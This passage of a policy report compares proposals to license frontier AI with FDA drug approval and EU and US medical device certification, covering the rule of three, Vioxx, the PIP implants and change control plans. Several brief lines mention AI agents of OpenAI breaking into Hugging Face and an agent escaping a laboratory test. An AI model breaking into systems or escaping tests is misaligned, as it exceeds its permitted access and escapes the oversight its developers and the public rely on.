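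Anderljung and colleagues suggest making officials wait before they can work for the companies they regulated, rotating staff between roles and subsidising smaller developers. Stein and Dunlop propose lighter requirements for small companies with few users, and compulsory industry fees to fund the regulator. But the AI Now Institute warns that fees can give companies leverage over the FDA, which must regularly submit its budget to those that pay. According to Javorsky, fees provide an estimated 47% of the agency's budget. In 2021 the FDA approved Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug, although none of the 11 voting members of its advisory committee had found that the trial supported the drug's effectiveness. A congressional investigation later found that the agency had worked too closely with the manufacturer. Advocates favour the FDA as a model, so they know that companies can capture a regulator,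 and their safeguards reduce that danger without removing it.

A licence might also be impossible to enforce. Kapoor and Narayanan pointed out that malicious developers would not apply for one, so the state would have to monitor data centres for large training runs. Falling costs would make this harder every year. Training an image classifier to a fixed standard became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019. Falcon, a leading open language model in 2023, was trained on 384 specialised chips for 60 days, which would cost about $800,000 at the lowest rental price they quote, $1.44 per chip-hour. They concluded that licensing would gain a few years at most.

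In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) shorten an earlier estimate, saying that models anyone can download are at most a few months behind the leading ones. Governments could limit the spread of nuclear weapons because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, whereas the methods for building AI are widely known. To keep dangerous abilities scarce, a state would have to license releases and restrict downloadable models, and it would probably demand more as models improved. Kapoor and Narayanan challenge advocates of such controls to say where they would stop. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect fast progress to continue, but they still expect highly capable models to be widely available.

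The objections about enforcement and concentration partly conflict, because a law that developers can easily evade will not do much to protect the largest companies from competition. Both can be true only if honest small developers obey the law while determined offenders ignore it. Javorsky answers that only a handful of companies can afford to build frontier models in any case. Even a delay of a few months may be useful, since Kapoor and Narayanan themselves say that testing before release, if done well, could give defenders time to prepare for a new ability.

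A licence can also make a developer control its own AI, a purpose their argument largely misses because they are mainly concerned with people who misuse AI. The agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI, one of the leading developers, so it made no difference how soon another company could build something similar. A regulator with authority over OpenAI could have required it to run the monitors it already had.

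Thierer and Chilson also doubt that one agency could have the right knowledge. AI poses different risks in transport than in music, and agencies already understand many of those fields. Tutt had already answered this argument, writing that the same algorithm might one day drive a car and fly a plane, and that officials who each saw one use would not learn from the others' mistakes. Existing agencies seem well placed to judge a medical or driving product, but an agent that escapes from a laboratory test belongs to no particular industry.

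They add that auditors would have to rank values such as privacy, safety and accuracy, which have no scientifically correct order, and that developers change their systems weekly or even daily. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) also see it as difficult to define the product and to estimate harms of unknown probability. Wasil and colleagues propose that the regulator make the choice of values openly by publishing its risk thresholds. Stein and Dunlop suggest that developers disclose planned and foreseeable updates in the initial risk assessment. This would help with routine changes, but not with abilities the developer did not expect.

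Opponents in the United States also have a constitutional argument. Thierer and Chilson say that AI produces speech, so requiring approval in advance looks like censorship before publication, which American courts rarely allow. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) accepts that the First Amendment may give models or their outputs some protection, but finds that this does not rule out regulation. A legislature could still write a licensing law, but the law would have to survive challenges under administrative law and define clearly when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model, so that the government follows fair procedures before taking that interest away.

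### What the opponents would do instead

Thierer and Chilson would have regulators assess each use of AI separately. Regulators would first look at whether markets, professional norms and existing law already deal with a risk, then give more help to the agency that knows the field. For frontier models, they favour voluntary testing, shared information about threats and early access for people who defend computer systems. American policy is currently closer to their approach. According to the Hoover Institution, an executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary testing framework and ruled out being read as authorising compulsory licensing.

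Narayanan and Kapoor put resilience first, as they had in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), meaning society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, whoever causes it. They would pay experts to find security flaws and use AI to test the defences of hospitals, schools and power grids. To guard against biological weapons, they would screen orders for synthetic genetic material and track dangerous supplies. They also support transparency rules, audits and legal protection for safety researchers. Unlike a licence, these measures still work if a dangerous model comes from abroad or from a developer who ignores the law.

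Anderljung and colleagues also want better screening of genetic orders, so the two sides can agree on much of this, but they disagree about whether it is enough. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that resilience requires legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, and that the US government's record is underwhelming. An advocate of licensing could fairly reply that their plan would require more of a weak government than licensing a few companies would. Kapoor and Narayanan could answer that a government unable to coordinate its own agencies would probably run a licensing office badly too.

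Some proposals combine elements of both approaches. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) opposes a single AI super-regulator but recommends that developers report harmful incidents and that outside auditors check their claims under government supervision. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose regulating large developers as companies rather than regulating each model or use. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued for starting with transparency laws, which would supply evidence for stricter rules later. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* (2026) objects that Amodei expects powerful AI within one or two years, which leaves little time to collect evidence and then legislate.

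### Where the two camps part

Four disagreements separate the advocates of licensing from its opponents:

1. Can a government license a system that nobody can guarantee? Advocates say it can, if it sets a tolerable level of risk. Opponents expect the standard to become either impossible to meet or a number that officials have made up.
2. Does liability after harm reach the worst cases? Advocates think a catastrophe would exceed any company's ability to pay, and that the threat of prosecution may not prevent it. Opponents would rely on existing law for ordinary harms and, in Kapoor and Narayanan's case, on stronger defences for the rest.
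3. Is evidence about AI good enough to decide on? Some advocates admit that it is not, and conclude that developers should wait or that a licensing rule would force them to improve it. Opponents conclude that officials would be guessing, at the expense of people who could have used the model.
4. Can a government run the gate fairly? Advocates trust independent funding, outside experts and limits on officials' later employment. Opponents believe that the largest companies would shape the rules anyway, and that a state with power over releases would keep extending it.

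## How drug approval accepts risk it cannot rule out

For more than 80 years, the FDA has approved drugs that nobody can guarantee are safe. A company has to show that its drug works and that the benefits justify the known risks, and the search for harm continues after patients start taking it.

Congress built this system in response to two disasters. In 1937 an American company sold Elixir Sulfanilamide, an antibacterial medicine dissolved in a poisonous solvent, which killed more than 100 people. The next year Congress required companies to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it. After thalidomide caused thousands of birth defects abroad, Congress added a requirement in 1962 to show that the drug works. Under the 1962 law, a company also needs the FDA's approval before it can sell a new drug, whereas previously it could start selling once a waiting period had passed without an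 objection. Manufacturers also had to show that drugs already on sale worked, and had two years to produce the evidence, according to a Supreme Court opinion published by FindLaw.

### From animal tests to a decision

Federal law controls a drug's human trials as well as its sale. A company first tests the drug in the laboratory and on animals. It then sends the FDA the results, details of how it makes the drug and a plan for the first human trial. Under the federal drug statute, reproduced in GovInfo's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, the trial may begin 30 days later unless the agency objects. The FDA can issue a clinical hold, which forbids a trial, at any time if the drug poses an unreasonable risk to the participants. Whether a risk is unreasonable depends partly on the disease and on how ill the participants are.

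Human testing normally has three phases:

| Phase | Main purpose | Usual number of people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | To find a tolerable dose and the most obvious toxic effects, often in healthy volunteers | 20 to 80 |
| 2 | To look for a first sign of benefit, and for common side effects, in patients | Up to several hundred |
| 3 | To confirm the benefit and weigh it against the side effects | Several hundred to several thousand |

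The late trials a company mainly relies on are called pivotal trials. Most of them randomly assign patients to the drug or to a comparison group, which receives a placebo or an existing treatment, so a difference between the groups probably comes from the drug.

A company can ask the FDA to agree in writing to the design and size of a pivotal trial before it starts. Once testing has begun, the agency can depart from the agreement only if the company consents or a senior official finds that a substantial scientific issue has arisen. A procedures defence gives a company no such assurance in advance.

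The company then files its application, which contains full reports of its safety and effectiveness investigations, the drug's composition, the manufacturing methods and the proposed label. Under FDA regulations reproduced by CustomsMobile, the application must also discuss the drug's benefits and risks and any studies the company plans to do after approval. The agency already knows much of this. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) note in *An FDA for AI?* that it sees the trials and their results on roughly the same schedule as the company does.

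The statute gives the FDA 180 days to decide, or longer if the company agrees. In practice the agency aims to decide on most new drugs within ten months of accepting the application for review, and within six months if the drug would be a significant improvement. If it finds the evidence insufficient, it tells the company what is missing, and the company can try again. A company can also appeal to a federal court, but the court must accept the agency's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them.

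Human testing and review take about eight years on average, and about one in six drugs that enter trials wins approval. *Innovation in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen, 2016) estimates the average cost of a new drug at $2.6 billion, using confidential data from ten companies. *Estimated Research and Development Investment Needed to Bring a New Medicine to Market* (Wouters, McKee and Luyten, 2020) uses public records and estimates a median of about $1 billion. Both figures include spending on drugs that failed and the return investors could have earned elsewhere. Carpenter and Ezell point out that the main cost of approval regulation comes from the experiments, not the agency's decision.

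### What the law means by "safe"

Section 355(d) of the statute requires the FDA to refuse approval if the company lacks "substantial evidence" that the drug works. That means "adequate and well-controlled investigations" from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug will do what its label claims.

The agency must also refuse approval if the tests do not show that the drug is safe under the conditions of use on the label. It does not have to find that the drug is dangerous, because "insufficient information" about safety is reason enough under the regulation as reproduced by CustomsMobile. The burden of proof therefore stays with the company.

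The statute does not define "safe", but the Supreme Court explained the word in *United States v. Rutherford* (1979), a case about Laetrile, a supposed cancer remedy made from apricot kernels. The Court said that few if any drugs are free of risk for everybody, and that a drug is unsafe if its possible benefit does not make up for its potential to kill or injure. Under this test, chemotherapy that poisons healthy cells can be considered safe for treating a deadly cancer but would not be for treating a mild rash.

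In 1998 the FDA approved even thalidomide, for a painful complication of leprosy, under strict controls to keep it away from pregnant women. The drug could still cause harm, but the agency was judging a different use, in patients who had more to gain, with precautions that nobody had taken in the 1950s.

Congress has since told the FDA to use a structured framework for weighing benefits and risks, but said the framework does not change the criteria for approval. The statute still sets no maximum rate of death or injury, so the limits proposed for AI by Tutt and by Wasil and colleagues would be more exact than drug law.

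### What 3,000 patients cannot show

The fairground ride that completed 3,000 runs without a failure illustrated a general rule. Suppose that *n* patients take a drug and none of them suffers a particular harm. If the true rate of the harm is *p*, the probability of seeing no cases is (1 − *p*) to the power of *n*. Setting that probability at 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) explained this "rule of three" to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* The answer was no, as these figures show:

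| Patients who took the drug with no case of the harm | Highest rate compatible with that result, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 33 |
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 1,500 | 1 in 500 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 6,000 | 1 in 2,000 |

A trial programme that gives a drug to 3,000 patients cannot exclude a harm that affects one patient in 2,000. There is about a 22% chance that none of the 3,000 would suffer it. If two million people later take the drug, about 1,000 of them will. Even the 22% figure assumes that doctors would recognise a case if they saw one. When the harm is a heart attack, which many patients would have had anyway, researchers must compare patients who take the drug with patients who do not, and they need many more people.

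Regulators know this and have agreed how much exposure to require. The international guideline ICH E1, *The Extent of Population Exposure to Assess Clinical Safety* (1994), covers drugs for long-term treatment of conditions that are not life-threatening. It normally calls for about 1,500 people to have taken the drug, including 300 to 600 patients for six months and at least 100 for a year. If none of those 100 has a serious reaction, this counts as reasonable assurance that no more than 3% of patients would have one within a year. The guideline calls for larger or longer studies in some cases, such as when animal tests suggest a delayed harm or the drug's benefit is small.

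The FDA does not rely on counting alone, so a limit of 3% is less alarming than it sounds. Carpenter and Ezell explain that regulators usually know what kinds of harm to look for. Many drugs strain the liver, for instance, and researchers have studied drug-induced liver damage closely enough to estimate its likelihood from standard measurements. Much of the uncertainty is therefore about how often a familiar harm will occur.

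### What comes to light after approval

Downing and colleagues (2017) measured how much the trials miss in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*. They followed all 222 new drugs and biological products that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010 until February 2017, for a median of 11.7 years. They counted a safety event if a product left the market for safety reasons, or if the FDA added a boxed warning, its most prominent warning, or issued a public safety communication.

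Seventy-one of the products, or 32%, had at least one such event. The 123 events were 61 boxed warnings, 59 safety communications and three withdrawals. The first event typically came 4.2 years after approval. Events were more frequent for biological products, psychiatric drugs and drugs the FDA approved close to its deadline.

About a third is a high proportion, but it doesn't measure how many approvals were mistakes, because in most cases the agency learned something serious about a drug and still thought patients should be able to have it. The study also cannot count harms that nobody has yet noticed. Its finding about deadlines may mean that officials hurried, or that difficult drugs took longer to review and were riskier to begin with. The study does show that approval rests on incomplete knowledge of a drug's dangers, and that serious revisions are routine.

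### Labels, restrictions and withdrawal

The FDA manages the remaining risk mainly through the label, which states the approved use, the dose, the known dangers and the patients who should avoid the drug. But the label only works if people follow it, and doctors can legally prescribe an approved drug for other uses, even if nobody has compared the benefits and risks of those uses.

For some drugs the agency also restricts distribution. Before an American doctor can prescribe thalidomide, the doctor and the patient must enrol in a programme. Women who could become pregnant must use contraception and take regular pregnancy tests, and only certified pharmacies may supply the drug. A company can therefore win approval for a very dangerous drug if it can control who receives it.

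The FDA can also require further studies and withdraw its approval. The statute allows withdrawal if experience shows that the drug is unsafe, or if new evidence, taken together with the old, means that the drug is no longer shown to be safe. On the second ground, the agency need not prove that the drug is dangerous. It must offer the company a hearing before withdrawing approval, but if there is an imminent hazard to public health, the head of the health department can suspend approval at once and hold the hearing afterwards.

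Vioxx, an arthritis painkiller made by Merck, tested these powers. The FDA approved it in May 1999, after trials in which about 5,000 patients had taken it without any apparent increase in heart attacks. The next year Merck had results from VIGOR, a trial in about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis. Heart attacks occurred in 0.4% of the patients on Vioxx and 0.1% of those on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen had protected the patients who took it, but the trial had no placebo group and so could not show whether that was true. The FDA and Merck discussed the label for more than a year before adding the heart findings in April 2002.

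Another Merck trial, APPROVe, settled the question by comparing Vioxx with a placebo in about 2,600 people who had previously had bowel polyps. In the trial, 46 patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, strokes or similar events, compared with 26 on the placebo. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after about 20 million Americans had taken it. *Risk of Acute Myocardial Infarction and Sudden Cardiac Death* (Graham et al., 2005) estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

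The rule of three explains only part of this failure, because the harm was not especially rare. In APPROVe, Vioxx caused roughly one extra event for every 140 patients who took it for a year, an effect that a trial of a few thousand people can detect. But many of the early trials were short, and VIGOR compared Vioxx with another drug that might itself have affected the heart. Doctors could not detect the harm by watching their own patients, because a heart attack in an older person gave them no particular reason to suspect a painkiller.

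Merck, not the FDA, took Vioxx off the market. In 2007 Congress gave the agency stronger powers to order safety studies and changes to labels after approval. Even so, the AI Now Institute finds that the FDA's ability to act falls significantly once a drug is on sale. A company must satisfy the agency to win approval, but once it is earning money from the drug, officials have to justify interfering. Patients can also sue over some harms from approved drugs, but they must prove that the drug caused their illness.

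### Wrongful approval and wrongful delay

A regulator can let a drug reach too many patients too easily, as happened with Vioxx, or too late, as happened with the beta blocker propranolol in the United States. It can make fewer mistakes of one kind by making more of the other, and economists have tried to work out whether the FDA has the balance right.

*An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) was the most influential early attempt to measure the effects of the 1962 law. After the law passed, the number of new drugs fell from about 40 a year to about 16. Peltzman estimated how many would have appeared without the law, based on the earlier relationship between new drugs and market size, and found that the law accounted for the whole fall. He found little sign that the drugs that still appeared were more effective on average. He concluded that patients lost far more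 from the missing drugs than they gained by avoiding useless ones.

Peltzman's method has two weak points. He inferred what drugs were worth from how much of them people bought, which is sound only if doctors and patients eventually find out what works. Companies may also have had fewer promising ideas in the 1960s for reasons unrelated to the law. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) tested the second possibility in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* by comparing the United States with Britain, which did not yet require proof that drugs worked. Over the 1960s, new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. So regulation probably reduced innovation, as Peltzman said, but by much less than the American figures alone suggest.

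A standard trial accepts a 2.5% chance that a useless drug will appear to work. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated the chance that would minimise the total expected harm from the side effects of useless drugs and the suffering of patients who go without useful ones. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has few treatments, the best figure was between 24% and 28%. For prostate cancer, which patients often survive for many years, it was between 1.2% and 1.5%.

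By this reckoning, the FDA is too strict about some diseases and slightly too lax about others, so whether it is too cautious depends on the disease. The exact figures depend on assumptions about how many experimental drugs work and how much harm their side effects do. They also concern the risk of approving an ineffective drug, which is easier to quantify than an unforeseen harm.

The agency already relaxes its standard for serious diseases. Under accelerated approval, it can accept an early sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, if the company later confirms that patients live longer or feel better. This gets useful drugs to dying patients sooner, but Downing and colleagues found safety events about twice as often for drugs approved this way as for other drugs.

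### One pivotal trial instead of two

For decades the FDA generally expected two pivotal trials before approving a drug. In February 2026 its commissioner, Marty Makary, and the head of its centre for biological products, Vinay Prasad, announced that one would normally be enough. In *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, Prasad and Makary (2026) start with the chance of a false positive. If a drug has no effect, one trial has a 2.5% chance of making it look beneficial, or 250 in 10,000. The chance that two trials will both do so is 2.5% of 2.5%, or about 6 in 10,000.

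Prasad and Makary argue that companies no longer test substances they know almost nothing about. Biologists can often explain how a drug acts and measure its effects in the body. Since 1997, the law has allowed the FDA to accept one trial with other confirmatory evidence, which might include animal studies or results from similar drugs. Under their proposal to require one trial by default, the agency could still ask for a second, for example if it did not understand how the drug worked. Prasad and Makary say the change would save companies between $30 million and $150 million for each trial avoided. However, *Estimated Costs of Pivotal Trials* (Moore et al., 2018) found a median cost of $19 million per trial for drugs approved in 2015 and 2016.

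Makary also told STAT, in *FDA to lower number of trials required for approval of drugs*, that one well-designed trial can have the same statistical power as two, which is correct if the single trial is large enough. But a second trial guards against mistakes that adding patients to the first would not reveal, such as a badly chosen comparison or careless work by one group of investigators. Prasad and Makary reply that two poor trials are no protection either, and that reviewers could examine one trial more closely.

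In practice the change was smaller than it sounded. BioPharma Dive reported that more than half of the 49 new medicines that reached the market in 2020 had only one pivotal trial. Kaplan (2026) reviewed the new drugs of 2016 to 2024 in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* and found that, from 2017, they most often had one supporting study. He worries that this weakens the evidence for both safety and effectiveness.

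The policy's legal standing is also uncertain. Makary announced it in a journal and resigned in May, and Turow (2026) warned in *FDA Leadership Upheaval* that a successor could easily reverse changes made without formal guidance. In June the FDA published a non-binding draft, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026). According to the Center for Science in the Public Interest (2026), the draft describes two ways to win approval with a single trial. A company can combine an adequate trial with strong confirmatory evidence, or a highly persuasive trial with confirmatory evidence from early research. Gardner (2026) reported in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner* that on 30 November the government named Brenner to replace the acting commissioner who had followed Makary.

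Other changes aim to speed up the process. Since June 2025 a pilot scheme has offered reviews of one to two months for drugs that serve national priorities, and by June 2026 it had produced seven approvals, Turow reports. The FDA (2026) has also told companies to send only the manufacturing data they need for a first human trial, which it thinks could save them 6 to 12 months. In February it proposed to consider whether treatments tailored to individual patients with rare diseases have a plausible biological mechanism, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a “Plausible Mechanism” Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026). Such treatments may never have enough patients for the rule of three to give a useful limit.

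The debate over requiring one trial or two has mostly been about whether drugs work, but a second trial also exposes more people to the drug before it goes on sale. If each of two trials gives the drug to 1,500 patients, dropping one raises the highest rate a harm could plausibly have without appearing in testing from one in 1,000 to one in 500. Prasad and Makary say that the FDA is pairing the new standard with an effort to collect better data on drugs already in use. Their policy would therefore leave more of the search for rare harms until after approval, when the agency has less power over the company and many more people are taking the drug.

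## How medical devices are certified and kept certified as they change

Unlike a drug, which is still the same molecule ten years after the FDA approves it, a medical device keeps changing as its manufacturer replaces parts, fixes software and adds features. A regulator has to decide how much checking each change needs. There are also far more devices than drugs, and Europe leaves most of the checking to private firms.

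### From risk class to CE mark

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), usually called the MDR, sorts devices into four classes, based mainly on how deeply a device enters the body, how long it stays there and how much harm it could do if it failed. Private firms called notified bodies assess the riskier devices.

| Class | Typical devices | Who checks before sale |
|---|---|---|
| I | Wheelchairs, bandages | The manufacturer alone, with exceptions such as sterile products |
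| IIa | Hearing aids | A notified body, which audits the manufacturer and reads a sample of its technical files |
| IIb | Ventilators, most infusion pumps | A notified body, which samples more of the files and reads those of most implants in full |
| III | Pacemakers, breast implants | A notified body, which reads the file of every device |

Software counts as a device if its maker intends it for diagnosis, treatment or another medical purpose. The more harm a wrong decision based on the software could do, the higher its class. General-purpose software is not a device, even when a hospital uses it. A general-purpose chatbot therefore does not fall under the MDR when a doctor asks it about a patient, unless its developer has offered it for medical use.

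The manufacturer first assembles a technical file. The file describes the device, its intended purpose, its design and how it is made. It also contains the test results and risk analysis, and explains how the device meets each applicable legal requirement. The manufacturer can show that the device meets many of these requirements by following an officially recognised standard.

The file must include a clinical evaluation, which gathers the medical evidence that the device works and that its side effects are acceptable. The evidence can come from published studies, the manufacturer's own trials or, within limits, trials of an equivalent device. Manufacturers of implants and class III devices must normally run their own trial. Otherwise, manufacturers decide how much evidence is enough, a freedom drug companies do not have, but they must justify their choice.

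The manufacturer then chooses and pays a notified body, a firm that a national authority has designated and supervises. The notified body audits the manufacturer's quality system (how the company controls design, production and complaints) and reviews the technical files. For some of the riskiest devices, it must also consult a panel of independent experts on the clinical evidence. It can depart from the panel's advice if it explains why.

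If the notified body is satisfied, it issues a certificate that lasts up to five years. The manufacturer signs a declaration that the device conforms to the law. It can then apply the CE mark and sell the device throughout the EU. The notified body audits the manufacturer at least once a year, and the manufacturer has to collect evidence from the device's use and report serious incidents.

### The residual-risk rule

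Annex I of the EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which contains the safety requirements, allows a device's risks if they are acceptable when weighed against the benefits to the patient. The manufacturer must also reduce those risks "as far as possible", which Annex I defines as reducing them as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. Without that limit, the duty would never end, because an engineer can always add another sensor or alarm. Annex I does not mention cost as a reason to stop.

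The manufacturer must reduce risks in a fixed order. It first tries to remove the hazard through safer design. If it cannot, it adds protection such as an alarm, and it relies on warnings and training only as a last resort. It must then assess the remaining risk, both for each hazard and for the device as a whole, and tell users about it. Even after these steps, the manufacturer fails if the remaining risk outweighs the benefit.

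Some products covered by the MDR, such as coloured contact lenses, have no medical purpose and so no patient benefit to weigh against their risks. Annex I therefore sets a stricter test for them, requiring that they pose either no risk or no more than the maximum acceptable risk consistent with a high level of protection.

### ISO 14971 and an infusion pump

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, turns the rule into a procedure. It defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. The manufacturer:

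1. describes the intended use and foreseeable misuse, and lists the hazards;
2. estimates the probability and severity of each harm;
3. compares each risk with criteria it has set beforehand;
4. adds controls, and checks that they work and do not create new dangers;
5. judges the overall residual risk against the benefits;
6. collects information after sale and reopens the analysis if an estimate proves wrong.

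Suppose a pump delivers a painkiller into a vein, and a motor fault makes it run too fast in one of every 100,000 infusions. In a tenth of those cases, the overdose seriously injures the patient before a nurse notices. That is one injury per million infusions, or ten a year if hospitals give ten million a year. This is more than the manufacturer's criteria allow, so it adds a sensor that stops the pump when the flow is too fast. But the sensor sometimes stops a pump that is working properly, and one in 1,000 of these stops injures a patient who needed the drug.

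| Design | Injuries a year from overdose | Injuries a year from false stops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sensor | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Sensor at normal setting: catches 99% of faults, one false stop per 10,000 infusions | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Sensor at sensitive setting: catches 99.9% of faults, one false stop per 1,000 infusions | 0.01 | 10 | 10.01 |

An engineer who looked only at overdoses would choose the sensitive setting, which makes the pump as dangerous as it was without a sensor. If the injuries are equally severe, the rule in Annex I points to the normal setting. The manufacturer could add an alarm so that nurses restart a stopped pump quickly. It would then weigh the remaining risk, about one injury a year, against the benefit of a steady dose. If hospitals later reported twice as many false stops as expected, the manufacturer would have to redo the calculation.

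ISO 14971 leaves the manufacturer to decide how many injuries are acceptable, and the notified body reviews its reasoning. The standard also covers harms whose probability nobody can estimate, which are common with software because software does not wear out at a measurable rate as a motor does. For these harms, the manufacturer has to list the possible consequences and use the list to decide what controls it needs. An AI developer that cannot estimate the probability of its model's misconduct could use the same method, but it would struggle to complete the list.

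### Two American routes

In the United States, the FDA itself decides whether the devices it reviews can be sold, but most of them face an easier test than drugs do. Normally only the riskiest devices need premarket approval, for which the company must give "reasonable assurance" that the device is safe and effective. A device counts as safe if its probable benefits outweigh its probable risks when people use it as directed. The FDA can accept weaker evidence than it usually requires for a drug, including partly controlled studies and well-documented case histories.

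Most other devices that need a review go through clearance, known as 510(k) after a section of the statute. The company notifies the FDA at least 90 days before sale and shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, called the predicate. Both devices must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the new device must be as safe and effective as the predicate, and the difference must not raise new kinds of safety questions.

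In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court noted that the FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours reviewing a premarket approval application and 20 hours on a 510(k) notification. The Court described the shorter review as focused on equivalence rather than safety. The safety of a device cleared this way is therefore only as well established as that of its predicate, the older device it was compared with. Many early predicates were already on sale in 1976, when Congress created the system, and the FDA had never reviewed them. Small differences can also add up as each new device becomes the predicate for the next.

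The FDA cleared the ASR XL, an artificial hip made by DePuy, in 2005 without a clinical trial. Its metal ball rubbed against a metal cup and shed debris into the surrounding tissue. DePuy recalled it and a related model in 2010, after surgeons had implanted about 93,000 of them worldwide. About one patient in eight had needed the implant replaced within five years.

A new low- or moderate-risk device with no predicate can take a third route, called de novo, in which the FDA assesses it directly. The device can then serve as a predicate for others. An AI developer could often show that a new model resembles its last one, but this would prove little if nobody had properly assessed the earlier model.

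### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants under the directive that preceded the MDR. Its notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a German testing firm. Bristows' *Case Analysis* (2017) recounts the discovery in 2010 that PIP had been filling implants with low-grade industrial silicone instead of medical silicone. About 300,000 women, possibly more, had received PIP implants. The company collapsed, and a French court later convicted its founder of fraud.

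TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice. It never tested an implant or looked at the company's business records, and PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before the auditors arrived. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, argued that checking PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have exposed the fraud. Because PIP was insolvent, she claimed €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017).

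In *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*, Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the European Court of Justice what the directive required of a notified body. The European Court of Justice (2017) answered that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or inspect business records, but had to take all necessary steps once it had evidence that a device might not comply. The court also confirmed that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but left national courts to decide whether patients can sue them (Palmer and Campbell, 2017).

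Those courts have disagreed. The German court dismissed Schmitt's claim in June 2017. In France, a commercial court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable to patients in 2013, regardless of whether PIP had systematically deceived it, according to the National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*. An appeal court overturned that judgment in 2015, but in 2021 the Paris court of appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent.

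PIP committed fraud and might have deceived a public inspector too, but the case exposed two weaknesses in delegated checking. PIP paid the notified body that checked it, and the law required that body to look for problems only if it already had grounds for suspicion. A private auditor of an AI company would have a similar commercial interest in keeping its client.

The MDR deals with part of this. Notified bodies must now visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and test samples or watch others test them. Manufacturers must also arrange enough financial cover for their potential liability, which should help patients if the manufacturer goes bankrupt. But manufacturers still choose and pay the notified bodies that check them.

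### Approving changes in advance

The rules also burden honest manufacturers, because an American company must normally make a new submission to the FDA before it changes a device in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This is a nuisance for a company that makes artificial hips, and a much bigger one for a company whose software improves each time engineers retrain it on new data.

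In 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve predetermined change control plans, in which a company describes its intended changes to a device as part of its original application. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the company can make those changes without applying again. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) says this may be particularly useful for AI devices designed to evolve over time. A plan can accompany a request for premarket approval, 510(k) clearance or de novo classification, according to McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices*.

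The current version of the guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A plan has three parts, as Vecchione explains in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*. The company describes the changes, sets out how it will develop, test and introduce them, and assesses their likely effects. The second part must specify the data, the retraining, the performance tests and their pass marks, and how updates will reach users.

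For example, the plan for software that flags possible bleeding in brain scans might allow the company to retrain it for a new brand of scanner if tests show with 95% confidence that the new version detects at least 90% of bleeds. If the new version detected 470 out of 500 bleeds (94%) in scans not used to develop it, the true rate would very probably be above 92%, so the update would pass. If it detected 47 out of 50, also 94%, the test could rule out only rates below about 85% because the sample is so small. The company would then have to test the software on more scans before releasing the update.

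The plan would not let the company use the software to look for tumours, or to decide on treatment without a doctor, because those would be new uses. Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* notes that a company can skip a new application only for changes the plan covers. A company that goes further without permission breaks the law, even if the new version is better.

The FDA assesses the company's test plan before the company runs the test, but does not usually review the results before an update goes out. The company therefore checks its own work, as PIP largely did. But it cannot switch to an easier test after a disappointing result, and inspectors can later compare its records with the plan.

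The method works only for changes that somebody can describe beforehand, such as retraining software to read scans from another machine. A plan for a frontier model would also need rules for unexpected abilities.

### The proposed EU reform

Europe is now considering whether its device rules are too strict. On 16 December 2025 the European Commission's *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules* (2025) set out amendments to the MDR and a related regulation on laboratory tests. According to Amand-Eeckhout's *Medical devices* (2026), an official evaluation had found that the rules caused unnecessary costs and administrative bottlenecks. Notified bodies had so little capacity that in 2023 the EU gave manufacturers until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device, to move older products to the new system.

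According to Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*, the proposal would end the fixed five-year recertification cycle, relax the classification of certain devices and create faster routes for breakthrough products. Crowell & Moring's *European Commission Proposes Simplifying the Rules* (2025) adds that it would reduce notified bodies' involvement and streamline clinical evidence requirements. It would also change how the EU AI Act applies to medical devices.

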